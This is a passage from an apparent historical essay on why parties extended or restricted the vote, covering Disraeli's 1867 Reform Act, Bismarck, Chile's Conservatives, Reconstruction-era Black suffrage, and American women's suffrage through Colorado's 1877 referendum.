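Carlisle, citing the historian Jonathan Parry, puts the number of borough voters in England and Wales at about 515,000 in 1865–66 and more than 1,250,000 in 1871. The county electorate grew much less. Carlisle combines several historians' estimates and concludes that the whole electorate grew by about 90 per cent, to roughly one man in three.

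A later law caused some of the increase by 1871. Many landlords and parish officers ignored the ban on compounding, and tenants who now owed several months' rates at once often could not pay. The new MP for Hackney estimated that officials had served 100,000 summonses in his constituency alone. In 1869 a Liberal government made compounding legal again, but required parishes to enter tenants' names in the rate book even when landlords paid. Carlisle argues that this little-known Act may have done more to widen the suffrage than the 1867 Act. Either way, a comparison of 1866 with 1871 measures the combined effect of both.

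### What the leaders knew

McLean argues that even experts could not calculate the effect of the amendments as the House considered them. Much of the evidence supports him. In Exeter, the deduction used to convert rent into rateable value ranged from 15 to 50 per cent across parishes, so two men with the same rent could fall on opposite sides of a £5 rating line. There was no central record of ratepayers. Gladstone knew the subject better than almost anyone, yet Hansard records that on 9 May, after nearly two months of debate on the bill, he was still asking Disraeli in the House whether a compounder could deduct his rate payments from his rent.

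Yet Lord Cranborne, a Conservative minister who later led the party as Lord Salisbury, calculated that Disraeli's proposals would enfranchise far more poor men than Disraeli supposed. He resigned with two other ministers before the bill of 18 March appeared. According to McLean, Clay also understood the statistics. Clay probably saw how far the bill could go when he urged his fellow Radicals to keep the Conservatives in office.

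These facts are easier to reconcile if the size of the change matters. Choosing between a £5 rental and a £5 rating was guesswork, but abolishing compounding would obviously admit a very large number of people. An MP had given the House a figure of 476,593 less than a fortnight before. Carlisle warns that the precision of Victorian statistics is often suspect, and the last few digits probably deserve little trust, but the error would have to be enormous to make the amendment a minor one. McLean thinks Disraeli did not care about the consequences.

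Disraeli may also have expected many of these men not to vote. He assured his party that only about a fifth of the men in the boroughs' 1,500,000 houses would qualify, and other Conservatives told one another that workers would not bother to pay their rates. It is hard to know whether Disraeli believed his own figure, since Saunders says he lied routinely to his colleagues and to parliament.

Even Cranborne calculated only the number and class of the new voters, not how they would vote, which a party hoping to win elections through them would most need to know. In 1858 Disraeli had at least asked the agents. McLean records no such enquiry about Hodgkinson's amendment, and Disraeli accepted it within hours, which left hardly any time for one.

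Disraeli's neglect of Scotland and Ireland also suggests that he did not see the new voters as his party's route to power. If he had, he would presumably have wanted to know about the new voters there too. Scotland and Ireland had separate Reform Acts in 1868, which McLean describes as giving a broader borough franchise than England's. McLean finds no evidence that Disraeli took an interest in either, and suspects that there were no Conservative agents in Scotland for him to consult.

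### The dispute over Disraeli's motives

Gertrude Himmelfarb's article *The Politics of Democracy* (1966) makes the best-known argument for a more principled Disraeli. It argues against the Whig interpretation, in which social progress made reform inevitable and Liberals were its natural authors. In her view, the Conservatives could pass a radical bill because they trusted ordinary people. They saw themselves as the national party and believed that the aristocracy and the working class had common interests. Liberals who saw voters as individuals with selfish interests had more to fear from a larger electorate. The Conservatives' beliefs, she argued, left Disraeli free to concede details without feeling that he was giving up anything vital.

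Robert Kelley, a historian of the period's politics, objected in a letter that the same journal printed with Himmelfarb's reply as *Correspondence* (1967). He asked why the Conservatives, if they had such confidence in the common people, had waited forty years to act on it, and why Disraeli had attacked Gladstone's bill only the year before. Himmelfarb asked in return why Gladstone, if he was such an ardent reformer, had resisted the wider bill of 1867. His own bill would have added only 400,000 voters, fewer than half of them working class.

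Her reply is a fair criticism of Gladstone, but it does little to defend Disraeli. Each man opposed the other's bill and supported his own, as one would expect if each mainly wanted his own party to settle the question.

F. B. Smith, who had written a detailed history of the Act, published a fuller criticism in *The "dependence of license upon faith"* (1969). He pointed out that between 1851 and 1864 the Conservatives had helped defeat three private motions to extend the franchise and three government reform bills. He accepted that Himmelfarb's thesis about the parties' beliefs "may well be true", but said that her evidence did not establish it on two central points. In *Commitment and Ideology* (1969), Himmelfarb replied that Smith had misunderstood her and that his own book repeated the Whig interpretation at several crucial places.

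Smith and Cowling both explain the Act mainly by what happened inside parliament. Cowling went furthest, acknowledging the large reform demonstrations but denying that they determined what MPs did. In his account, party leaders were competing for advantage, and the contents of the bill changed as their tactics required. Parry later called the result "the most unintentional revolution in the history of British politics".

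Saunders accepts that parliament made the decisions but rejects Cowling's view that it was isolated from the world outside. MPs read newspapers, argued about France and America, and brought these ideas into the chamber. He also argues that Disraeli had a longer-term aim than beating Gladstone. The Conservatives' resistance to reform in 1832 had left them with a reputation for distrusting the people, and a second Liberal Reform Act would have confirmed it. A Conservative Act that went further than the Liberals dared could change that reputation.

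This is an electoral motive, but it differs from strategic enfranchisement because a better reputation might attract existing voters, and the party would not need to know how the new voters leaned. Saunders's reviewer, Miller, adds that Conservative candidates in the towns had been trying to look more moderate since the late 1850s. Saunders replies that they lost nothing by favouring "reform" in general, and that most still opposed lowering the borough qualification.

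Some evidence suggests that Disraeli wanted the new voters themselves. On the night the bill passed the Commons, he told the House that the great body of the people had more sympathy with Conservative values than the narrower class of skilled workers did. If he had believed this all along, household suffrage would have been a sensible choice, since Gladstone's £7 line would have admitted only the artisans most likely to vote Liberal. The landed party in Llavador and Oxoby's model avoids a partial extension for much the same reason.

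But the bill that Disraeli introduced in March would have denied the vote to most of the people he praised in July. Cowling also quotes a memorandum to Derby, dated the day before the speech, recommending that the government use the final debate to say it trusted the people of England. The Conservatives already had the bill by then and needed a way to present it.

The evidence therefore favours parliamentary advantage as the main reason for the Act's timing and size. The letters of 1866 are about dividing the Liberals. In the spring of 1867 Disraeli fought Gladstone's amendments but accepted larger ones from Liberal backbenchers, whereas a party choosing its voters would have paid more attention to whom each amendment enfranchised. Disraeli probably also wanted to improve the party's reputation, as he had been looking for a reform that would revive it since 1857. McLean thinks that Disraeli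 eventually won over urban voters by appealing to the Empire, but dates that appeal to the 1870s, after the Act had enfranchised them.

Some historians had suggested that each party enfranchised the other's natural supporters, with Conservatives giving the vote to urban workers in 1867 and Liberals giving it to farm labourers in 1884. Himmelfarb objected in a footnote that farm labourers tended to vote with their Conservative landlords. She thought all such theories were suspect because it was so easy to invent plausible but contradictory ones.

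### Seats, boundaries and the limited vote

The Conservatives were much more careful about seats. Carlisle cites the historian K. T. Hoppen's view that Disraeli cared less about winning more votes than about making Conservative votes count for more. The Act lowered the county qualification only to £12 and gave English counties twenty-five of the fifty-two seats it redistributed. Disraeli also threatened few sitting members, avoiding the mistake Gladstone had made in 1866. Some of the seats he abolished belonged to boroughs that had lost their members for corruption and so had nobody in the House to defend them.

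The new borough boundaries could matter as much as the number of seats. If a suburb lay outside the boundary, its better-off householders could vote in the county, where they might outvote Conservative farmers. Extending the boundary to include the suburb would move them into a borough that the Liberals probably held already. Disraeli had wanted something like this since 1857. He appointed Conservatives as the commissioners who drew the new boundaries, and McLean reports that the commissioners secretly showed their conclusions to the party's agents before reporting to parliament. The agents were involved in the boundary changes from the beginning, as they had not been when Disraeli accepted Hodgkinson's amendment.

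The House of Lords added another protection. The largest cities were to have three members each, but Lord Cairns, a Conservative, carried an amendment that gave each voter there only two votes, a system known as the limited vote.

Suppose a city has three seats and 10,000 voters, of whom 5,500 are Liberals and 4,500 Conservatives. If each voter has three votes, the Liberals would win all three seats. With two votes per voter, the Liberals have 11,000 votes in total. If they split these evenly among three candidates, each gets about 3,667, and the Conservatives can take two seats by running two candidates with 4,500 votes each. The Liberals would do better to run only two candidates and concede the third seat.

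With 7,000 supporters, however, the Liberals can give three candidates about 4,667 votes each, and no Conservative can get more than 3,000. A party with more than 60 per cent support can win every seat if it spreads its votes evenly, and a minority with more than 40 per cent is sure of one member.

Joseph Chamberlain's Liberals in Birmingham spread their votes evenly by dividing the city into three parts and telling their supporters in each part to vote for a different pair of candidates. They won all three seats at every general election from 1868 to 1880, and most historians have concluded that the limited vote failed. McLean disagrees, because the Liberals had more than two-thirds of the vote in Birmingham and would have won all three seats under any rule of this kind. Where the parties were closer, the Conservatives could win a seat they would otherwise have lost.

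McLean thinks Salisbury, the former Cranborne, was the only politician who understood this by 1884. Gladstone's government was then trying to extend household suffrage to the counties, where the Conservatives had most to lose. Salisbury led the Conservatives in the House of Lords, which refused to pass the bill until the government agreed to settle the distribution of seats too. The party leaders negotiated the terms in private that autumn. The resulting Act of 1885 divided most of the country into single-member districts and ended the limited vote.

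Salisbury might prefer districts to the limited vote because districts could give the Conservatives a seat in a city where they were a minority. In a hypothetical three-seat city with 30,000 voters, 10,500 of them Conservatives (35 per cent), well-organised Liberals can take all three seats under the limited vote. If the city is instead divided into three equal districts, and one includes a prosperous suburb with 6,000 Conservatives, the party wins that seat by 6,000 votes to 4,000, even though its other 4,500 supporters lose in the remaining two. If the boundaries split the suburb evenly between the three districts, however, the Conservatives lose all three seats.

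Cranborne resigned in 1867 over the number of poor men who would get the vote in the boroughs. In 1884 he accepted household suffrage in the counties as well, in return for a share in deciding how the country would be divided into constituencies.

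## Extending the vote to groups assumed to be loyal

Disraeli accepted hundreds of thousands of new voters in 1867 without finding out which party they preferred. Other politicians have enfranchised a large group because they believed its members would vote for their party. If the group is large enough and nearly all of it does so, the party can outnumber its opponents.

A party can extend the vote to a group it assumes is loyal without changing its programme, but it needs a reason to expect the group to vote together. In the nineteenth century the reason was usually dependence on a landlord, devotion to a church or a king, or gratitude.

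### Bismarck and the peasants

Otto von Bismarck became Prussia's chief minister in 1862, during a dispute over the army budget with a liberal majority in the lower house of parliament. The electoral system helped the liberals. Officials divided the voters of each district into three classes, each of which paid a third of the direct taxes and chose a third of the electors who picked the deputies. Suppose a district's first class is its 5 richest men, its second is the next 15, and its third is the other 80. If the first two classes are liberals and the third is royalist peasants, the liberals choose two-thirds of the electors with a fifth of the voters, whereas the royalists would win by 80 to 20 if all votes counted equally.

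In April 1866 Prussia proposed that the German Confederation, a league of states that included Austria, call a parliament elected directly by universal suffrage. Prussia argued in the motion, reprinted in German History in Documents and Images, that a fixed date for the parliament would stop the states from dragging out their talks on federal reform. Bismarck was franker in private, writing that month to Prussia's ambassador in London that in a loyal country with monarchical traditions, universal suffrage would remove the influence of the liberal middle classes and so produce monarchist election results.

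Bismarck's forecast of how most of the population would vote was recorded before the reform. The political scientist Colomer, quoted by Llavador and Oxoby, thinks Bismarck expected peasants loyal to the king to obey their landlords and employers at the polls as well. Llavador and Oxoby's own model predicts that landed conservatives will sometimes favour universal suffrage.

Loyalty to the king differs from obedience to a landlord, which the landlord can enforce only if he knows how his workers vote. The new suffrage was secret, but in a later statement that Hanover College reprints, Bismarck called universal suffrage just, "provided always that voting be not secret", and said that secrecy was incompatible with the German character. A politician who relied only on affection for the king would have had little to fear from a secret ballot, so Bismarck may have been counting on landlords too.

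Bismarck also called universal suffrage a weapon in the war against Austria. Austria ruled many non-German peoples and could hardly match an offer to let the whole German nation elect a parliament. Prussia won the war that summer. In August the surviving north German states agreed to hold elections by universal suffrage, as *The Formation of the North German Confederation* recounts. The first took place in February 1867.

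German liberals celebrated the new suffrage, according to German History in Documents and Images, although they would have preferred to give more weight to property and education. Engels had predicted in April 1866 that the middle class would accept it after some resistance (*Marx-Engels Correspondence 1866*). He thought Bismarck was copying the French emperor Napoleon III, who had used universal male suffrage to support his personal rule.

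Bismarck would have kept his office even if the peasants had voted for liberals, though he would have faced a more difficult parliament. *A History of Western Society* describes the new federal legislature as weak, and as chancellor he answered only to the king of Prussia. The conflict with Austria seems to better explain why he offered the vote in 1866, and his view of the peasants explains why he thought it was safe.

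### Chile's Conservatives and the rural vote

Under Chile's constitution of 1833, a man needed a certain amount of property or income to vote. *Democratización vía reforma* (Valenzuela 1985) puts the income threshold at 200 pesos a year in Santiago and 150 in the provinces, and reports that legislators thought every working man earned that much. But it was difficult to prove. Local boards drew up a new register before each round of elections, and the councils that appointed them usually owed their seats to the government. The boards readily registered policemen, public employees and members of the National Guard, whom the government could direct to the polls, but could turn other men away for lack of proof.

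The need to prove an income mattered to Chile's Conservative Party, which defended the Catholic Church and had many landowners among its leaders. Some of the landowners' workers were *inquilinos*, tenant labourers who received land and grazing rights instead of wages and so had no pay records. Small farmers nearby often depended on the big estate for seed on credit and access to markets, and few of them could document an income either. The authorities let a landowner's men register without much trouble as long as he backed the official candidates, but they could ask for papers if he opposed the government. The Conservatives were moving into opposition in the early 1870s and broke with the governing Liberals at the end of 1873.

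In June 1872 the Conservative deputy Zorobabel Rodríguez proposed requiring registration boards to accept any literate man who applied. A draft electoral law already presumed that a man who could read and write had the necessary income, but if anyone objected, three voters had to swear that he did. Rodríguez wanted to make the presumption conclusive. His first version, which made literacy the only test, lost by 29 votes to 26, with only one other Conservative voting for it. Another deputy then proposed keeping the old tests and adding the conclusive presumption, and this version passed by 29 to 27.

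The proposal became law in 1874. Valenzuela (1996), in *Building Aspects of Democracy Before Democracy*, attributes this to a short-lived alliance between the Conservatives and the anticlerical Radicals. The two parties disagreed about almost everything to do with the Church, but both wanted to stop the government from deciding who won elections.

In the Senate, the Conservative leader Manuel José Irarrázaval argued that legislators had already accepted that even farm labourers had the income required to vote, so asking for more proof would only help the registration boards favour their own party. In the speeches Valenzuela quotes, no one predicts how rural men would vote. He infers the Conservatives' electoral interest from the landowners' hold over their workers and from changes in the registers.

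| Registered voters | 1863 | 1872 | 1878 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agricultural occupations | 5,534 (25%) | 16,698 (34%) | 70,966 (48%) |
| Artisans and other skilled workers | 3,742 (17%) | 9,994 (20%) | 32,260 (22%) |
| All occupations | 22,228 | 49,047 | 148,737 |

People who worked in agriculture made up just over half of the increase in voters after 1872. As Valenzuela cautions, many landowners were not Conservatives, so the party cannot have been responsible for all of these new voters.

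The literacy rule is also hard to reconcile with a plan to enfranchise every dependent peasant. In 1875 only about 30 per cent of Chilean males over seven could read and write, and illiteracy was concentrated in the countryside. But registration boards may not have applied the rule strictly. The president was among those who complained that many registrations in 1878 were fraudulent, and Valenzuela suspects that a number of the new voters could do little more than sign their names. The 1874 law had also transferred the power to choose board members from the councils to the largest taxpayers in each locality. In rural areas, many of these taxpayers would have been landowners.

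Llavador and Oxoby say the Conservatives extended the vote to poorer farm people whose support they expected. Valenzuela's evidence suggests a narrower aim, since most of these men already met the income rule and the Conservatives wanted to keep hostile officials from blocking them. The party could also expect help from priests. Valenzuela thinks sermons did much to form party loyalties, though they also produced anticlerical voters.

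### Republicans and Black voters

Landowners in the American South opposed the Republicans, who in 1867 gave the vote to men who had been slaves a few years earlier. Most of these men worked for Democrats, so the Republicans could not expect employers to deliver their votes. But the party had reason to expect their support because it had abolished slavery.

Valelly considers this the only case of strategic enfranchisement on a very large scale in American history. In his account, the Republicans acted because they were in "mortal danger". Before the war, the Constitution had counted three-fifths of the slaves when allotting House seats and electoral votes. After abolition it counted all the former slaves, so the Southern states would have more power in Washington than before the war, even if only white men could vote there. President Andrew Johnson wanted to readmit them on that basis. The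 Democrats would then have been strong in both the North and the South, and the Republicans only in the North.

How much the Republicans could gain from Black voters varied by region. In South Carolina and Mississippi most of the population was Black, and the party had little other support. In the border states, which had kept slavery but stayed in the Union, Black people were a smaller but still useful share of the population: more than a fifth in Maryland, about a sixth in Kentucky, but only about a fourteenth in Missouri.

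In most Northern states, Black people made up 2 per cent or less of the population, and many white voters were hostile to Black suffrage. In a hypothetical Northern state with 100,000 voters, enfranchising 1,500 Black men who all voted Republican would add 1,500 votes to the party's margin. But each white Republican who switched to the Democrats would reduce that margin by two, because the Republicans would lose a vote and the Democrats would gain one, so 750 defections would cancel the gain.

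Republicans had good evidence that this was a danger. Before the war, almost every state referendum on Black suffrage had failed by a wide margin. Wisconsin's voters approved it in 1849, but most opponents had stayed home, and officials set the result aside. Voters in Connecticut, Wisconsin and Minnesota rejected it in 1865, as did voters in Ohio, Kansas and Minnesota in 1867. Iowa and Minnesota accepted it in 1868.

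Congress could act in the South without holding a referendum in the North. The Reconstruction Acts of 1867 put ten Southern states under military authority and had the army register Black men as voters. To regain their seats in Congress, these states had to adopt new constitutions that let Black men vote. According to Valelly, the share of Black men in the United States who were eligible to vote rose from 0.5 per cent in December 1866 to 80.5 per cent a year later.

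The new Black voters in the South did much of the organising themselves. Valelly describes them travelling in groups to register and vote, sometimes armed, despite white hostility. Republican clubs, families and neighbours pressed people to take part. Black voters had to organise against their employers, whereas in Chile a landowner could bring his workers to the polls.

In the 1868 election, Republicans defended Black suffrage in the South but said the loyal states should decide the matter for themselves. They changed course after winning. In February 1869 Congress passed the Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deny anyone the vote because of race, and enough state legislatures had ratified it by early 1870. Ratification by legislatures avoided referendums, and the next congressional elections were more than a year away when Congress acted.

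The timing of the Fifteenth Amendment is consistent with a party trying to limit its losses among white voters. The amendment offered the Republicans new voters in the border states and made it harder for Southern Democrats to repeal Black suffrage if they returned to power. But the Republicans could expect to gain so little in most of the North that electoral calculation does little to explain why they extended the reform there.

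### The campaign before the war

The Republicans had been arguing about Black suffrage since they founded the party in the 1850s, and other parties had done so for much longer. In recorded votes between 1785 and 1821, mostly in state legislatures and constitutional conventions, Jeffersonians (the forerunners of the Democrats) supported it 40 per cent of the time and their Federalist rivals 45 per cent. Between 1830 and 1860, support was 12 per cent among Democrats, 45 per cent among Whigs, 57 per cent among Republicans and 84 per cent among members of third parties. The parties had divided on the question before anyone could expect millions of freed slaves to join the electorate.

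Some politicians of the period made electoral forecasts. An Ohio Democrat said around 1850 that "every negro in Ohio is a Whig" and that the Whigs "have too many voters now". In Rhode Island, Whigs dropped their opposition to Black suffrage in 1843 to win the Black community's support during an armed dispute over the state's constitution.

If such forecasts had decided most votes, legislators' positions should have depended on how many free Black people lived in their districts, or on how close elections there were. Neither made a significant difference. Legislators were more likely to support Black suffrage where the antislavery Liberty and Free-Soil parties did well, and less likely where more of the population was enslaved. This evidence is not conclusive, because a legislator might have voted for his party's statewide interest whatever his own district was like.

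Black activists persuaded the radical abolitionists of the 1830s that fighting slavery also required fighting racial discrimination in the North. Abolitionists then sent legislatures large numbers of petitions for equal suffrage. From 1840 their supporters could also vote for the Liberty Party, which particularly threatened the Whigs. Whigs who then supported Black suffrage were often trying to keep white antislavery voters rather than win Black ones, as McConnaughy would expect.

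Party leaders mostly tried to avoid the subject of Black suffrage. In Connecticut, where a constitutional change had to pass in two sessions, Republicans and their allies in the 1850s would vote in one session to remove the word "white" from the suffrage rules, and the leadership would keep the measure off the agenda in the next. During a referendum in Iowa, some local Republicans printed ballots that offered only a no vote. A Republican in Minnesota told his colleagues that he personally favoured Black suffrage, but that the party could survive in his part of the state only if the constitution said "white". The 57 per cent figure probably overstates Republican support, because proposals came up more often where Republicans favoured the idea.

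Republicans had another way to protect themselves from the South. Under the Fourteenth Amendment, which Congress passed in 1866, a state that kept men from voting would lose House seats in proportion. Enforcing this would have taken away the Democrats' extra seats without giving any Black men the vote, and with almost no loss to the North. Most Southern states refused to ratify the amendment, and Congress then turned to Black suffrage. By then many Republicans already believed in it and had arguments ready. George Boutwell, a Republican congressman, made both the partisan and the moral case in an 1865 speech, telling his audience that the party's only way forward was, "thank God", also "the path of justice".

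Calculation therefore explains the timing, and also why Congress began with the South, where the votes were, and left the North until after the election of 1868. Republican leaders would probably have gone on avoiding the question without the threat from Johnson's plan. But the aim predated this calculation, and if there had been no earlier campaign for it, they would have struggled to find a majority in Congress for a policy that their own voters kept rejecting.

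### Removing the other side's voters

A party that can identify loyal groups can usually identify disloyal ones too, and some parties have taken the vote away from them. In the spring of 1850 the left won by-elections in Paris, and the conservative majority in the French National Assembly responded with a law that made voters prove three years' residence. The law removed 2.8 million men from the electorate. Like the two-year rule Disraeli proposed in 1867, it excluded people who moved to find work, many of whom supported the left. Llavador and Oxoby say that conservatives restricted the vote to an elite in which their own supporters dominated. "Elite" seems too strong, since more than six million men could still vote, but a party can gain a great deal by excluding 2.8 million voters if many of them support its opponents.

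Southern Democrats took much longer to remove Black voters. Valelly compares the process to a war of attrition, in which violence and fraud reduced the Black vote for years without ending it. Northern Republicans still had a reason to intervene in 1890, because Southern Democrats were winning House seats that they would have lost in fair elections. The Republicans proposed a Federal Elections Bill that would have put House elections under federal judges' supervision.

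After the bill failed, Republicans gained strength in the North and in the new Western states, which made up for the seats they were losing in the South. Democrats then used their control of Congress in 1893 and 1894 to repeal most of the laws that protected Black voters, so another attempt would have taken far more effort, and the Republicans gave up. Neither party enforced the Fourteenth Amendment's penalty.

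Once Southern Democrats realised that the federal government would not interfere, they relied less on violence and more on law. They introduced poll taxes, literacy tests, and ballots that illiterate voters found hard to use. They also closed their primaries to Black voters. Because Democrats won almost every general election in the region, the primary usually decided who took office.

Before the Civil War, several Northern states took the vote away from Black men even though their free Black populations were too small to decide many elections. One explanation is that parties still acted out of partisan calculation, but less to win the next election than to hold their existing coalitions together. The Democrats needed the support of Southern slaveholders to win the presidency, and slaveholders feared that slavery would be harder to maintain if free Black people became equal citizens anywhere.

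Events in Pennsylvania support this explanation. At a constitutional convention in 1837, the leaders of all the main parties urged their members not to raise the subject of Black suffrage, for fear of provoking abolitionists. One member proposed a whites-only suffrage anyway, and a majority that included members of both parties voted it down. Newspapers across the country reported the vote. Democratic leaders in the state then consulted Southern politicians, including John Calhoun of South Carolina, and organised a petition campaign against Black suffrage. When the convention returned to the question a few months later, members of both parties warned that letting Black men vote would endanger the Union. Seventeen delegates, from every party, changed their votes, and the restriction passed.

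New York's 1821 convention is the best case for an electoral motive. The leaders of the Bucktails, the dominant Jeffersonian faction, told their members that Black voters in New York City supported the Federalists, but a large minority of Bucktails joined their opponents to defeat the first attempt at disfranchisement. The convention later agreed to let only wealthier Black men vote, a compromise that drew as many supporters from the Bucktails' rivals as from the Bucktails. Partisan advantage can therefore explain what the leaders wanted but not why a majority passed the compromise.

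Irish landlords had created large numbers of poor tenants with just enough property to vote, known as forty-shilling freeholders, and expected to control how they voted. In 1828 freeholders in County Clare defied their landlords and elected Daniel O'Connell, the leader of the campaign for Catholic rights. The next year the Tory government allowed Catholics to sit in parliament and at the same time raised the property qualification in the Irish counties from forty shillings to £10. The higher qualification removed most of the voters who had rebelled, but it also made Catholic emancipation easier for the government's Protestant supporters to accept, so it fits the electoral and coalition explanations equally well.

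## Women's suffrage in the American states

Republicans had good reason in 1867 to expect that freed slaves would vote for them. Politicians had much less basis for predicting how women would vote, because women belonged to every class, church and region, and most lived with men who already supported one party or another.

*The Woman Suffrage Movement in the United States* (Mead, 2018) describes a struggle that ran from a convention at Seneca Falls, New York, in 1848 to the Nineteenth Amendment in 1920. For most of that period, women had to persuade the states one at a time because the Constitution let each state decide who could vote. The legislatures of two western territories, Wyoming and Utah, gave women the vote in 1869 and 1870. By 1920, according to McConnaughy, thirty states had given women significant voting rights, though some let them vote only for certain offices.

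### A group in every district

Women lived in every district, so women hostile to a party would also vote in the districts it held. For example, a party with the support of 45, 52 and 60 per cent of the men in three districts holds two of the three seats when only men vote. If an equal number of women get the vote, and the party is six points less popular with them than with the men in each district, its shares fall to 42, 49 and 57 per cent and it loses the second seat. If it were six points more popular with women, it would gain no seats, because its share in the first district would rise only to 48 per cent.

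Many politicians doubted that women would vote differently from men. McConnaughy describes a common belief that a husband or father cast a "family vote" for everyone in his household. Anyone who believed this expected women, if they voted, to vote like the men at home. Each party's share of the vote would then hardly change, but the parties would have up to twice as many people to canvass.

Politicians could also guess how women would vote from the organisations they joined. Petroff, who studies the temperance crusades, reports that in the 1890s the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which campaigned against alcohol, had nearly twenty times as many members as the National American Woman Suffrage Association, counting the Union's junior branch. A politician might therefore have expected women to vote for prohibition, which would have worried anyone who relied on brewers and saloon-keepers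 for money and votes.

Some states first let women vote only in school or town elections, and Teele suggests that this may have let politicians observe women as voters. A school election could show whether women would turn out, but it was a poor guide to which party women would choose for governor.

Enfranchising women was less risky for a party where there were fewer of them. According to the City of Fort Collins' *Women's Suffrage in Fort Collins*, women would make up 30 per cent of Colorado's electorate after reform. Reform would therefore add about 43 voters for every 100 men, compared with nearly 100 in a state with equal numbers of men and women. A party six points less popular with women than with men would lose 1.8 points of its total vote share in Colorado, compared with 3 points in a state with equal numbers.

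Braun and Kvasnicka (2010), in *Men, Women, and the Ballot*, find that the scarcity of women was the most important factor behind the West's lead in granting women the vote. This fits both the idea that reform there put less of men's power at risk and an older theory that western leaders offered suffrage to attract settlers. Moehling and Thomasson (2020), in *Votes For Women*, review studies that try to separate the competing explanations, and conclude that no single theory accounts for women's suffrage in the United States.

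### Competition and mobilisation

In *Forging the Franchise* (2018), Teele explains how politicians could come to favour reform despite these doubts. She starts with close competition for power, because a party that might lose the next election has to look for more voters, while one that wins easily can keep relying on those it has.

The party then needs some reason to think that women would help it. A suffrage movement's petitions, meetings and membership show how many women want the vote and what else they want. Its local branches and experienced organisers could also bring women to the polls, which makes the new votes easier to win. A party that expects to gain from these votes has a reason to support reform, and it can act if it also controls enough of the legislature.

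Politicians can learn more about how women would vote from a broad suffrage movement than from a narrow one. If all the activists in a state are lawyers' wives, a politician learns little about the likely votes of farm women or factory workers. McConnaughy warns that activists are not necessarily typical of the group they speak for, so even a large organisation could mislead politicians.

Competition between parties does not obviously favour reform, however. In a close election, a small lead among women could decide which party wins the state. If both parties make the same forecast, the one expected to trail among women should oppose the bill. Uncertainty can lead both to support it. *How the Vote Was Won*, a history of suffrage in the western states, observes that no one knew how women would tend to vote until they did so. Each party could therefore hope to gain. Each might also fear that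 if women won the vote later, they would punish whichever party had blocked them.

Teele applied the argument to the American states in a Journal of Politics article, *How the West Was Won* (2018), and in *Remember the Ladies*, the American chapter of her book. The chapter uses growing membership in a large non-partisan suffrage organisation as the sign that women had formed a broad coalition, and measures competition by how contested each state's legislature was. Teele also compiled state membership figures for the temperance union from 1884 to 1919 and recorded which cities had political machines. Political machines exchange jobs and favours for votes, so they have less need to look for new supporters.

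She concludes that a broad coalition of women and a competitive legislature were both crucial to winning politicians' support. Her account implies that suffrage would make little progress in a state where one party had a safe majority, even if the movement was large, or where hardly anyone was campaigning, even if the legislature was closely divided.

The claim that suffrage depended on party competition as well as women's organising is hard to establish from a few dozen states. Women may join a suffrage society because victory already looks close, in which case rising membership is partly a result of politicians' support. The South had one dominant party and comparatively weak suffrage organisations, which fits the argument, but its white politicians were also determined to prevent any change in the election laws. When comparing the South with the West, it is therefore easy to mistake an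 effect of race for an effect of party competition.

Even if closely divided legislatures were reliably linked to reform, the politicians' motive would still be unclear. They might have wanted women's votes, or feared losing the votes of men who cared about women's suffrage.

### Votes from women and votes from men

McConnaughy examines both who could grant the vote and how the people demanding it could influence those decision-makers. She contrasts strategic enfranchisement with what she calls programmatic enfranchisement, in which politicians extend the vote because some of their existing voters want them to.

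A party will enfranchise a group strategically only if three conditions hold. It must have good evidence that the group will vote as a bloc for the party, be in enough electoral danger to need those votes, and have enough seats to pass the law alone, because its opponents can be expected to vote against a measure designed to defeat them. A party that needs a two-thirds majority to amend a state constitution will seldom hold that many seats and still be in electoral danger. McConnaughy thinks the Republicans met all three conditions after the Civil War, but that parties could hardly ever have such evidence about women.

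Programmatic enfranchisement requires politicians to believe that men who now support them will leave if women are refused the vote, even if they do not know how women would vote. A Republican in a close district might expect women to divide evenly between the parties and still vote for suffrage to keep the support of 500 members of a farmers' organisation that had endorsed suffrage. Politicians of both parties can face this pressure, so a suffrage bill can win votes from both.

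These two kinds of enfranchisement call for different campaigns. To get parties to compete for their votes, women should hold mass meetings and show that they agree with one another, preferably about which party to support. The suffragist Abigail Scott Duniway tried something like this around 1892 in her speech *Woman Suffrage and the Republican Party*, in which she reminded Republicans of women's past loyalty to them. But a small organisation with money and skilled lobbyists may be better than a large one at putting pressure on men's representatives, provided it can offer something useful to a union or a farmers' group.

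McConnaughy argues that politicians discount a group's endorsement unless they expect the group to act on it, and that they look for groups with a record of swaying votes. Unions and farmers' organisations had their own reasons to be serious about women's suffrage. Some already had women members, and a larger electorate could make these organisations look more powerful to legislators.

In a shorter account, McConnaughy gives women's organising a central role because their resources and skills secured these partnerships. The influence that moved legislators still had to come from men who could vote. Persuading politicians one at a time was slow, and much of the work was lost whenever members left office, as state legislators often did after a term or two.

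Teele and McConnaughy both predict reform when elections are close and women are organised, so much of the evidence fits either explanation. What politicians wrote before reform would help distinguish them. Estimates of which party women would support would favour Teele's explanation, while worries about losing the support of farmers or union members would favour McConnaughy's.

### Third parties

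In McConnaughy's account, a small party can be an especially good ally for suffragists. It usually has little money and few experienced organisers, and suffragists could supply both. It also risks less than a major party by upsetting voters, since most of them already vote for its rivals.

Major parties can use a third party's results to estimate how many voters they could lose or win back. Suppose the Republicans receive 46,000 votes in a state, the Democrats 44,000 and a new party that favours women's suffrage 10,000. Either major party could become dominant by attracting most of the 10,000, and might try to do so by adopting some of the new party's policies. But neither can tell from the vote totals which policies attracted those voters. The Populists, a party of farmers and workers founded in the early 1890s, also wanted cheaper credit, silver money and control of the railways, and many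 of their voters probably cared much more about these than about votes for women.

Third-party legislators can also bargain directly. In a chamber of 48 Republicans, 46 Democrats and 6 Populists, neither major party can elect a speaker alone, so the Populists can ask for a suffrage bill in return for their votes. Until 1913 state legislatures also chose United States senators, and a small party could withhold its votes in those elections too.

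McConnaughy gives Illinois as an example of this kind of leverage. In 1913 members of Theodore Roosevelt's Progressive Party held the balance of power in the state legislature, which gave women the vote for president and for many local offices. It could do this by ordinary law, because the federal Constitution lets each legislature decide how to appoint presidential electors. Giving women the vote for governor would have required an amendment to the state constitution.

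### Colorado in 1893

Colorado's 1876 constitution contained an unusual clause that suffragists had worked to include. It allowed women's suffrage to become law by simple majorities of the legislature and the voters, without the two-thirds majority that a constitutional amendment required. Frost, Chomic and colleagues (2002), in *Why Did Colorado Suffragists Fail to Win the Right to Vote in 1877*, show that much else had to change before women could use the clause.

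Colorado's men rejected women's suffrage in an 1877 referendum. The state suffrage association was only a year old and relied on a small group of activists and on visiting speakers from the national movement, who were unpopular with local people. Henry Blackwell, a national leader who had campaigned there, blamed the defeat mainly on the lack of support from political parties.

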